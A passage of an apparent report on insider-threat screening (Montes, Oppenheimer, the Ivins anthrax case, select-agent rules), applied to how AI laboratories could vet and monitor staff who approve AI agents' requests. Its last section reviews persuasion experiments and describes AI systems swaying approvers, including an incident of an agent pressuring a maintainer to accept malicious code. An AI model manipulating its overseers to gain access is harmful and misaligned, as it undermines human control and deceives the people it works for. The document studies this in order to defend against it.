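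In Herbig's figures, sex is a much weaker predictor once offenders are compared with the wider workforce. Of the 67 offenders who began after 1989, 61 were men, or about ten for every woman. But she also cites an estimate that about four times as many men as women held government and military jobs with access to secrets. Allowing for that, men were only about two and a half times as likely as women to become known offenders. The calculation is rough because many of the 67 had no clearance. Comparable figures for grievances or family crises among ordinary staff are much harder to find, so it is hard to make the same correction for them.

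Hindsight is another problem, because investigators search an offender's life far more thoroughly than anyone else's and already know about the crime. In 1980 people who knew Montes described her to the FBI as loyal, very moral and compassionate. After her arrest, analysts attributed her spying partly to an immature, self-serving personality and a wish to retaliate against authority. They may have been right, but unlike the people who described her in 1980, they were trying to explain why she had spied.

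Montes also fits the model unevenly. She had lied on her application, and DIA's response in 1986 was poor. Yet she had no obvious personal crisis before her recruitment, and she got on well at DIA. Anger about a war in another country is a stress that a manager would not normally notice. The critical path fits an employee in crisis better than one who has calmly decided that the other side is right, and gradual persuasion could easily produce the second kind. An AI laboratory could use the model to train managers to help staff through a crisis, but it shouldn't treat the four factors as a score for disloyalty.

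### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

Security officials had known for years about Oppenheimer's left-wing past. His brother had belonged to the Communist Party, and so had his wife before he met her, and in the 1930s he gave money to causes the party supported. In early 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but didn't tell security officers for months, and when he did, he made up parts of the story to protect his friend. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his file in 1947 and cleared him anyway.

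In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. Nearly four years later William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. His reasons included Oppenheimer's old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December 1953 the Commission sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his associations, but one accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision.

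A board of three men heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. All three considered him loyal and good at keeping secrets, but two voted against restoring his clearance. They said he had disregarded security rules, was open to influence and had not always been frank. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, partly because they thought more enthusiasm from him would have encouraged other scientists to join the work. The third member, the chemist Ward Evans, objected that the Atomic Energy Commission had known nearly all of the damaging facts when it cleared him in 1947.

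On June 29, 1954, the Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one. The majority opinion relied on Oppenheimer's associations and on what it called defects of character, mainly his lies about Chevalier. The majority said he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Commissioner Thomas Murray went further in a separate opinion and called him disloyal, because Murray defined loyalty to include obeying the security rules.

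Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb probably played a part in the loss of his clearance. His associations and lies predated his 1947 clearance, but his advice on the bomb came after it and appeared in Borden's letter, in the charges and in the board's reasons. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had also taken the opposite side in the dispute over the bomb. But Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, and he had visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953, which the majority held against him. A fair panel might have refused him clearance on those grounds alone.

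Oppenheimer did not get a fair hearing. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The board's members studied his FBI file with the Commission's attorney before the hearing, while his lawyers couldn't see much of the evidence. Afterward, the Commission's general manager recast the case against him in a recommendation that his lawyers never had a chance to answer.

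In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules, and that its leaders had cared more about discrediting Oppenheimer in the debate over nuclear weapons than about protecting secrets. She also said that evidence of his loyalty had grown stronger with time. She did not reconsider whether his lies justified revoking his clearance. Her order came 55 years after his death, too late to restore his career, though it could still repair his reputation.

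The Commission could have protected its secrets without judging Oppenheimer's loyalty. He was by then only a consultant, and his contract was due to expire the day after the vote. His friend and fellow physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that officials who no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice could have stopped asking for it. An AI laboratory that has doubts about someone can often protect its secrets the same way.

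### Dissent and disloyalty

Officials can't observe loyalty directly, so they tend to judge it by things they can, such as opinions and friendships. Oppenheimer openly gave his opinion to officials who had asked for it, while Montes learned to hide hers. If officials penalize unwelcome opinions, they will punish honest dissenters most, and anyone who means harm will learn to keep quiet. After Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, any government scientist who doubted a weapons program had a reason to say nothing.

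AI laboratories need researchers to say when a model seems unsafe or a launch is premature, even if their managers want to finish the project. A security team that treated such criticism as evidence of disloyalty might remove the approvers most willing to refuse a dangerous request.

Still, there are good reasons to keep a test of allegiance. Cuban intelligence generally recruited people through their beliefs rather than money, and it succeeded with Montes, Velazquez and Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for about 30 years with his wife. A scheme that considered only debt, drugs and crime would give investigators no reason to ask about those beliefs. Herbig's latest group suggests that such cases are not rare among known offenders.

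An employer may also need to act before anyone can prove a crime. In August 2001, while the FBI was still gathering evidence against Montes, Defense Department officials wanted grounds for dismissing her in case prosecutors could not bring charges. The allegiance guideline gives an agency such grounds. Without it, officials with strong evidence that someone serves another cause might have to leave that person in place or invent another reason for removal, which would be harder to challenge honestly.

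The two cases suggest that a fair test could separate open disagreement from secret action. Oppenheimer argued against a policy openly to the people responsible for it, whereas Montes secretly helped a foreign government to defeat one. An AI laboratory could tell its staff that no opinion will count against them if they state it openly and leave the decision to whoever is responsible. It could treat secretly taking direction from outsiders, or planning to get around a decision, as grounds for removal. The people who judge a case should not include anyone on the other side of the underlying argument, as Strauss was, and the accused person should see the evidence.

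Such a rule would probably have protected Oppenheimer's right to oppose the bomb, but not his lies about Chevalier. It would not have exposed Montes any sooner, because until 2000 nobody had good evidence that she was doing anything more than disagreeing.

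## The anthrax letters and the screening of biologists

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organizations. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a civilian microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. His case started a dispute over whether university biologists should be screened the way missile crews are.

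### How the FBI came to blame Ivins

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Bruce Ivins. All five people who died were infected with the same strain of anthrax, Ames. Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects and for a time focused on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army institute until 1999. Hatfill had access to the Ames strain there, and in 2001 he filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax, though he had a persistent infection that could explain them.

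By 2007, new genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of spores, which Ivins had created and looked after. They ruled out Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms where it was kept. They then examined everyone else who could have reached the flask and concluded that only Ivins had both the skill and the opportunity.

The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he did not usually do, and he couldn't explain why. His vaccine program was in trouble before the attacks and revived after them. The letters came from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside the offices of a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. But the Department of Justice also reported that the envelopes had no fingerprints or hair on them, and that the fibres on them matched nothing from the searches.

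Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins took an overdose. He died on July 29, 2008, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI asked for an independent review of its science. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the government closed the case in February 2010 while that review was under way.

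The Department of Justice had called the link between the mailed anthrax and Ivins's flask conclusive. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (National Academies, 2011) concluded that the laboratory evidence could not support that claim by itself. The review did not assess the traditional forensic or behavioural evidence, and it offered no opinion on Ivins's guilt. He may well have sent the letters, but nobody has proved it in court.

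### What his psychiatrists knew

In 2009 federal judge Royce Lamberth authorized a panel to study Ivins's mental health and look for lessons that might prevent another attack. Its nine members, mostly psychiatrists, could read his sealed treatment records. In March 2011 they reported that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980. They believed this history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and so from working with anthrax.

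About a year before the institute hired him, Ivins had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. He gave her name on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records, CBS News reported. In NTI's *Risky Business*, panel member Ronald Schouten said Ivins had put question marks beside the items about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms.

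Lake (2012), in *Mar. 25*, a blog discussion of the case, reproduces the panel's explanation of why the information never reached the people who granted him access:

- Ivins left important facts out of what he reported about himself.
- Investigators did not ask for his medical records, pursue inconsistencies in his answers or interview him to clear them up.
- Some clinicians gave incomplete replies, and investigators did not press them.
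- Clinicians failed to report significant information that they knew or could have found in other therapists' notes.

Ivins had signed several waivers, so privacy law did not prevent his clinicians from speaking, although some may have believed it did. Several who treated him before 2001 did not know he had a clearance and said they would have advised against it.

But his psychiatrist from 2000 to 2008 continued to support his full access to anthrax, even after recommending that he go into hospital against his will because he was suicidal and homicidal. The panel therefore recommended that a clinician who has never treated the person should judge their fitness for duty. An AI laboratory that used medical assessments would need the same separation, because a therapist who wants to help a patient keep a job is badly placed to decide whether the patient should have access to model weights.

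Ivins came across to colleagues at work as a harmless eccentric. Schouten told reporters that the panel was impressed by Ivins's ability to "wall-off" parts of his life, according to The Washington Times (2011).

The Army was also slow to act after the attacks. It granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, CBS News reported. He lost access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house. He could still enter other laboratories until March 2008, when the Army suspended him for failing to report an accident immediately.

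The Los Angeles Times' *Delving into the suspect's state of mind* reports one reason for such delays. A Pentagon spokesman said that revoking a suspect's clearance would probably jeopardize the investigation, and that the department took quieter precautions instead. An AI company that suspected an engineer would have the same problem, since cutting off access would alert the engineer and leaving it in place might let the engineer steal model weights. The company could require everyone on the engineer's team to get a second person's approval before accessing them, which would protect the weights without singling anyone out.

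### Judging Ivins in hindsight

The panel assumed that Ivins was guilty. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI on the case (ABC News, 2011). *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011), a critical post on the blog emptywheel, contrasted the panel's certainty with the doubts the National Research Council had published a few weeks earlier.

Ivins drove for hours at night to look at sorority houses, and he posted parcels from distant towns under false names. These habits look like rehearsals to anyone who believes he posted the anthrax letters, but in 2000 they would have looked like signs of a troubled man, and very few troubled people become mass murderers. The panel studied one scientist, so it could not say how many others had alarming records and never hurt anyone. None of its members believes that a profile of a bioterrorist exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity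 Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

Ivins's colleagues' behaviour is also hard to judge. The panel criticized them for not reporting his visible decline during his last months at the institute. By then he knew the FBI suspected him, which could have caused much of the decline whether he was guilty or innocent.

Some of the panel's criticisms hold up even if Ivins was innocent. He had burgled two sorority houses, and an employer could reasonably refuse to give a burglar access to anthrax. The investigators also had the name of a psychiatrist and did not call her, which was a mistake given what they knew at the time. An AI laboratory can check for such mistakes before a disaster by sampling its screening files and counting the leads that nobody followed up.

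### The FBI's risk assessment

American biologists already faced some screening when the FBI named Ivins. Under a 2002 law, anyone who wanted unescorted access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government lists as especially dangerous, needed a favourable security risk assessment from the FBI. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert group that advises the government, described the process in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

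Applicants gave their fingerprints and answered questions about crime, drug use, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then searched federal databases for a fixed list of disqualifications, which included a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution and suspected involvement in terrorism. Approval lasted five years. During that time, the FBI received an automatic notice if police arrested and fingerprinted an approved scientist, and it had recently begun to check names against some databases about every six months.

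The FBI refused 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 percent, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 succeeded. NSABB took the low refusal rate as a sign that universities and other employers were already screening out unsuitable applicants. The National Research Council pointed out that the rate could equally mean the criteria were too loose, and that nobody could tell which without knowing how many dangerous people had applied.

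Ivins kept his access to anthrax until late 2007, so he presumably passed this assessment. Voluntary psychiatric treatment, including voluntary hospitalization, does not disqualify anyone. In July 2008 he threatened people during group therapy, and doctors had him committed. According to Lawfare, the panel believed this had prevented a mass shooting. The commitment would have disqualified him, but the Army had already barred him from its laboratories, and he died within weeks.

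The assessment could also be too harsh. A disqualification was permanent, however old the offence, and an appeal could correct only factual errors. The National Research Council recommended letting applicants explain the circumstances, as people seeking security clearances can. An AI laboratory could apply a fixed list of disqualifications cheaply, but it would need an appeal that considers circumstances to avoid losing a good researcher over something that happened when they were 19.

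### The argument over a national program

Some officials and experts wanted to go much further and put everyone with access to select agents into a program like the nuclear one. The Army, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health already had reliability programs for some of their biologists. A national program might have added psychological tests, drug tests, reviews of medical records and continuing observation by supervisors.

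Supporters could point to Ivins. A search of criminal databases finds little about a person who has never been convicted, but his medical file contained a great deal. The behavioural panel later sided with the supporters, recommending that employers require consent to the release of complete medical records as a condition of access, and that reviewers read all of the records and interview the clinicians who wrote them. Their argument is weakened by the fact that Ivins had already signed waivers, which the Army could have used to learn much of what a new program would have revealed.

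In May 2009 NSABB advised against a national program. Its first objection was that the tests don't predict who will do harm. The board looked for ways to measure the qualities it wanted in a scientist, such as emotional stability, a positive attitude to safety rules and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. It found that psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but that identifying someone with malevolent intent is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Debt, affairs and foreign contacts might make someone easier to coerce, but none of them shows that a person would give in. NSABB called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that includes both graduate students and tenured professors. The rarity of real offenders also makes these tests inaccurate, as it does polygraph screening.

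The board also worried that the program would hurt recruitment. It expected some talented young scientists, who can choose among many fields, to avoid one that required psychological tests and access to their medical records. Research might move out of universities, or to countries with looser rules. If the program drove away people who would have developed new vaccines, it could harm public health more than a malicious insider would.

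NSABB also worried that heavy screening could isolate select-agent researchers from other scientists, and that this isolation might even make an insider attack more likely. The nuclear programs developed around secret work, but almost all research on select agents is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities, where researchers share samples with foreign colleagues.

Security clearances were also expensive and slow, and psychological screening needed trained professionals, who would have to repeat it regularly. Most universities had neither the staff for this screening nor a way to handle the legal and privacy problems.

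NSABB added that screening protects pathogens less well than warheads. Most select agents exist in nature, so a terrorist might get them from soil or an infected animal instead of a laboratory. They also multiply, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, and an inventory may not show the loss. Similarly, a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. But the weights of an unreleased model have no natural source, so screening the people who hold them blocks a larger share of the ways to obtain them than screening microbiologists does for pathogens.

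The board's case has some gaps. It rejected reliability tests for lack of evidence, but it recommended engaged leadership and a "culture of responsibility" largely because the people it consulted said these worked best. Its warnings about recruitment were predictions, and it gave no figures on scientists who had left or stayed away. The board acknowledged in a footnote that it had received no briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation. It judged the value of reviewing medical records two years before the contents of Ivins's became public.

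NSABB supported some screening. It wanted the FBI to make its six-month checks permanent and to disqualify people suspected of domestic terrorism, and it wanted employers to speak to an applicant's previous employers instead of relying on letters of reference. Individual laboratories could set up their own reliability programs, provided they recorded the costs and results. An AI laboratory could keep such records from the day it starts screening, when it can still compare recruitment before and after.

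The two-person rule also found little support at a 2009 meeting with scientists and others, according to Imperiale's presentation *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*. Having a second scientist present during every long experiment would heavily burden a small laboratory. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, he prepared the spores while working alone at night, and a rule against working alone would have made this much harder, whatever his doctors knew. AI laboratories could apply the rule more easily, since a colleague can approve a change to a training run from another room.

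### Monitoring by colleagues

The National Research Council's 2009 committee doubted that any test could identify a future attacker during hiring. Employers use "integrity tests", questionnaires about honesty and past conduct, to predict theft and absenteeism with some success, but the committee found no research linking the results to the kinds of betrayal that matter for national security. Personality tests such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory can reveal mental disorders, but studies of imprisoned terrorists have found that mental illness is no more common among them than in the general population. Terrorists usually have some attachment to a cause and to others who share it.

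A program designed around Ivins might catch another person like him by looking harder for psychiatric trouble, but it would miss a healthy scientist whom a friend had gradually persuaded that releasing a pathogen was justified. The committee also warned that such tests, like the polygraph, could lead an employer to relax other precautions.

The committee had more confidence in observation by colleagues and managers. It cited research suggesting that attackers rarely act on impulse and often give signs beforehand, which staff can be trained to recognize. Much of this research consists of case studies of attackers, so it has the same weakness as the critical-path model.

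One of the committee's examples was a scheme run by the American airline pilots' union. A pilot who thinks a colleague is too stressed to fly can contact a committee of trained volunteers, who talk to the colleague and may suggest professional help. The volunteers keep no written records and are independent of the airline's management. An AI laboratory could set up a similar scheme for exhausted or distressed engineers, who might accept help more readily if their manager never heard about it. It would be less useful against spies, because without records nobody could connect a weak suspicion to later evidence, as investigators did with Montes. The committee wondered whether staff who report each other for safety reasons would still do so if a report might lead to a criminal investigation.

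The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity expected most worrying behaviour to be the temporary result of something like a divorce or a death in the family. Colleagues who have learned to look for distress might not report someone whose beliefs have changed.

### Rules for the most dangerous agents

The government compromised by dividing the list of select agents by risk, as both NSABB and the National Research Council had suggested. President Obama ordered the change in 2010, and rules issued in October 2012 created a top group, called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep reviewing it afterwards. They must also train staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. The FBI's assessment still applies to every select agent, but under the 2012 rules it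 is valid for three years instead of five. These requirements were still in force in early 2025.

Each laboratory writes its own suitability procedures, so a university and an Army institute can set quite different requirements for their staff. This avoids the single national program that NSABB objected to, and a laboratory that thinks psychological tests are useless can leave them out. But a scientist whom one laboratory rejects might satisfy another. AI companies that each designed their own screening would have the same problem unless they agreed on a common minimum standard.

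The best evidence on whether such rules drive scientists away concerns the earlier laws of 2001 and 2002. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues counted papers and authors in anthrax and Ebola research. Both fields grew after 2002, probably because the government spent far more on them, and new authors kept arriving. But authors also left at a higher rate than before, while researchers studying a less regulated bacterium did not. Each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before.

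These results give some support to both sides. Contrary to some fears, biologists did not abandon the field, but more of them entered and left it, and the work became much less efficient. The study could not separate the effect of screening people from that of secure buildings, inventories and paperwork, and new funding may have hidden some losses.

Evidence about the 2012 suitability rules is thinner. AAAS (2014) presents the concerns and suggestions of participants at a workshop on personnel security held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, two university associations and the FBI. Researchers could measure the rules' effect on staffing by comparing how often scientists leave Tier 1 work with how often they leave work on the other select agents, which requires the FBI check but not the suitability review.

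## AI persuasion experiments and what screening could detect

The schemes that protect warheads, secrets and pathogens mostly depend on colleagues to notice when a person's beliefs change. Colleagues may see very little if an AI system influences an approver in private conversations. Experiments can measure how far such conversations shift opinions and how long the shift lasts. Screening can detect a shift only if it is large enough to stand out and lasts until the check.

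### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work, which first appeared in June 2026.

Three of the experiments concerned British policy. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

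In every group of human persuaders except the ordinary online workers, people had good reason to try hard because the best performer won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
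|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. The last row does not add up to quite the same total because the lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

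Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally answered in under a second, with about 294 words. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it wait a minute and a half and limited its answers to about 55 words. These restrictions also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

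An AI laboratory could apply a similar limit when an AI system asks staff for permission to act. It could also replace the chat with a short written request. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model, and 52 percent more with another. A short request would leave out some detail that approvers find useful. Even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained for the task.

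The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This was a real decision, but a very different one from widening an AI agent's permissions.

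### How much of the change lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

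A single conversation therefore has little effect after half a year, but an approver may talk to the same AI system every day. If ten conversations each left 1.9 points and the effects added up, the total would be 19 points. They may not add up, because a tenth conversation may only repeat arguments that the person has already accepted or rejected.

Some studies have found less fading over shorter periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated harshly, and stricter about acts they had rated mildly. On a nine-point scale, the harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and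 were 4.7 after two weeks.

The study is small, and its design makes it easy to mistake ordinary drift in ratings for persuasion. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing people in the same direction. Ratings in the control condition started close to the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger trial in which the chatbot pushed some people toward the extremes would be more convincing.

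The experiment closest to gradual persuasion varied an AI model's warmth and involved no argument. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce warmer and colder versions. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant. Participants were assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy.

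After a month, people who had talked to warm versions scored about 5 points higher on a measure of belief that AI is really conscious than people who had talked to cold ones. They also saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points. Among another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, beliefs about AI consciousness a month later did not clearly differ between the warm and cold versions. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation or four-week study, so the contrast between the two is only suggestive.

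Most participants still thought AI is not conscious. But an approver who comes to think an AI system can suffer might be more willing to give it more freedom, and no single conversation would stand out as the cause. A company could reduce this risk by giving approvers a plain, businesslike version of its model. Participants found the colder versions just as helpful, and grew to like them more over the month.

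Other studies leave open whether the effects of repeated persuasion build up. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people immediately after manipulative conversations, with no follow-up.

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published *Talk2AI*, a dataset of four weekly chatbot conversations with each of 770 Italian adults. Other researchers can use it to study whether persuasive effects accumulate over repeated conversations. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only these 770 finished with usable data, and people who stay for four weeks of debate with a chatbot may not be typical.

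### Who is easier to persuade

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether a laboratory could choose approvers who are hard to persuade. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. People who scored high on "need for cognition", or enjoyment of hard thinking, resisted best. A questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion also predicted who would give in, but each standard deviation made a difference of only about 3.9 percentage points. Expertise in the subject did not predict resistance.

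These differences are too small to justify rejecting anyone, and applicants could work out which answers make them look thoughtful and independent. The finding on expertise is harder to apply because the first experiment used psychology students, few of whom would have been experts in physics. Still, it is a reason not to assume that knowledgeable staff are safe.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 participant characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The AI beat the human persuaders in nearly every subgroup. Its lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The comparison measures the AI's advantage over humans, not how persuadable each group was, but it gives no sign that the advantage disappears for any type of person.

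### From paid participants to trained approvers

Most people in these experiments had little reason to defend their opinions. They had volunteered for paid surveys, and nothing happened to them if they changed their minds about a policy. Approvers should be harder to persuade because they have professional duties, know more about the subject and may have to justify their decisions to a colleague.

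Other differences point the opposite way. An approver often depends on the AI system for information about the system's work, and may be under pressure to approve a project. Knowing that the other party is an AI may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, so a colleague who disagrees with the AI may start at a disadvantage.

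Approvers also rarely find out quickly whether they were right. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned to distrust bad advice. They followed an always-wrong adviser 21 percent of the time and an always-right one 67 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded participants 48 percent of the time, and the always-right one only 38 percent. An engineer who grants an agent too much access may see no bad result for months, which is much closer to the condition without feedback.

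People can resist pressure from an AI. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared people who did and did not read a warning before talking to a persuasive AI, and concluded that the warning offered some protection. A laboratory could give such warnings at almost no cost. It should probably repeat them, because *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that participants who talked with an AI over four weeks gained no lasting skill at spotting false news.

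The experiments show that AI systems can shift ordinary people's opinions, but they don't show how often AI would persuade approvers. None of them tested a personnel screening scheme. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) says that researchers had acknowledged the wider threat but not yet studied it systematically. A laboratory could run its own trial by asking volunteer approvers to judge invented requests, with a persuasive AI arguing for some of them.

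### Signals a laboratory could collect

Four measures might reveal a change in an approver's beliefs, or the attempt to bring one about.

| Measure | Signal | Likely false positives | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude surveys, beginning when a person takes the post | Answers that have moved away from the person's first ones | People who have learned from events or new research | High with names attached, low if anonymous |
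| Observation by colleagues | New arguments, secrecy, or unusual devotion to an AI system | Dissenters, eccentrics and people under strain | Moderate to high, because staff watch each other |
| Audits of approvals | Consent to requests that other reviewers would refuse | People with unusual cases or defensible judgments | Low, because the decisions are already company business |
| Review of conversations with AI systems | False claims, flattery or repeated pressure from the AI | Staff whose AI gives long, detailed and useful answers | High if reviewers read everything, lower if they read only the AI's messages |

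Attitude surveys have the most research behind them because persuasion experiments also use them. But an approver whose job depends on the answers has a reason to lie that participants in an experiment do not. Opinions also do not reliably predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, and the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to act. An individual's beliefs may still affect their behaviour, but a large shift on a survey does not necessarily mean a large risk.

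Gradual change is also hard to detect. If someone's answers move by one point a month, they will never look unusual beside last month's. The laboratory would have to compare each survey with the person's first, but over several years most thoughtful people will have changed their minds about something.

Anonymous surveys of a whole team could work better than screening individuals. Suppose one person's answers vary randomly by about 20 points between surveys. The average for 400 people would then vary by only about one point, so a five-point shift across the team would be obvious even if no individual looked different. If the company gave a new AI model to a randomly chosen half of the team, it could compare the two halves to see whether the model was changing its users' views. These surveys could expose an AI system that was influencing the whole team, though they could not identify a captured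 individual.

Colleagues might notice what a survey misses, as one did with Montes. They would have less evidence if the influence came from private conversations, and the person influenced may be unable to tell them about it. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than a neutral one, which suggests that many had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. Observation would be weakest if the same AI system had talked to the whole team, since one person's changed views would not stand out if everyone's had changed in the same way.

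Audits look at decisions instead of beliefs. A laboratory could give a sample of approved requests to a second reviewer who has not talked to the AI system involved, and ask whether that reviewer would have approved them. It could also plant requests that an approver ought to refuse. Planted requests may also help approvers learn to distrust bad advice, because they would provide the quick feedback that helped participants do so in the study by Jones and colleagues. The laboratory should tell staff in advance that it sends such requests, or they may feel that it is trying to trap them.

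Reviewing conversations can reveal attempts at persuasion, whether or not they succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract factual claims from persuaders' messages and check them by web search. Their participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims, so such software might catch false claims that an approver misses. It would be poor at checking claims about a company's internal systems, such as an agent's statement that it cannot finish a task without wider access. It would also miss persuasion that relies on true but one-sided facts.

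Screening conversations could intrude considerably on employees' privacy. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with telling the AI personal information at an average of 68 out of 100. An employee may likewise tell a workplace assistant about a divorce or an illness. The laboratory could limit the intrusion by having software examine only the AI's side of the conversation and send a passage to a human only when it contains a specific problem. It would also have to guard the records. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

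Audits of approvals seem the best place to start, since they are the least intrusive and directly relevant to the harm. Automated review of the AI's messages would be a useful addition. Named surveys seem the least worthwhile, because they are intrusive and a person who means harm can give the expected answers.

### Checking 400 approvers every month

Suppose a company has 400 approvers, of whom 4 have been won over to another party's cause. That is ten times the proportion of spies in the polygraph example, where most of the people who failed a single test were innocent. Each monthly check of all 400 wrongly flags 5 percent of the 396 unaffected people, or about 20. The share of unaffected people the company flags at least once in a year depends on the monthly false-positive rate *f*.

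Share flagged at least once = 1 − (1 − *f*)¹²

If *f* is 0.05, the share is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent (182 people). If *f* is 0.005, it is about 6 percent (23 people). A monthly check that seems accurate can therefore put nearly half the staff under suspicion within a year.

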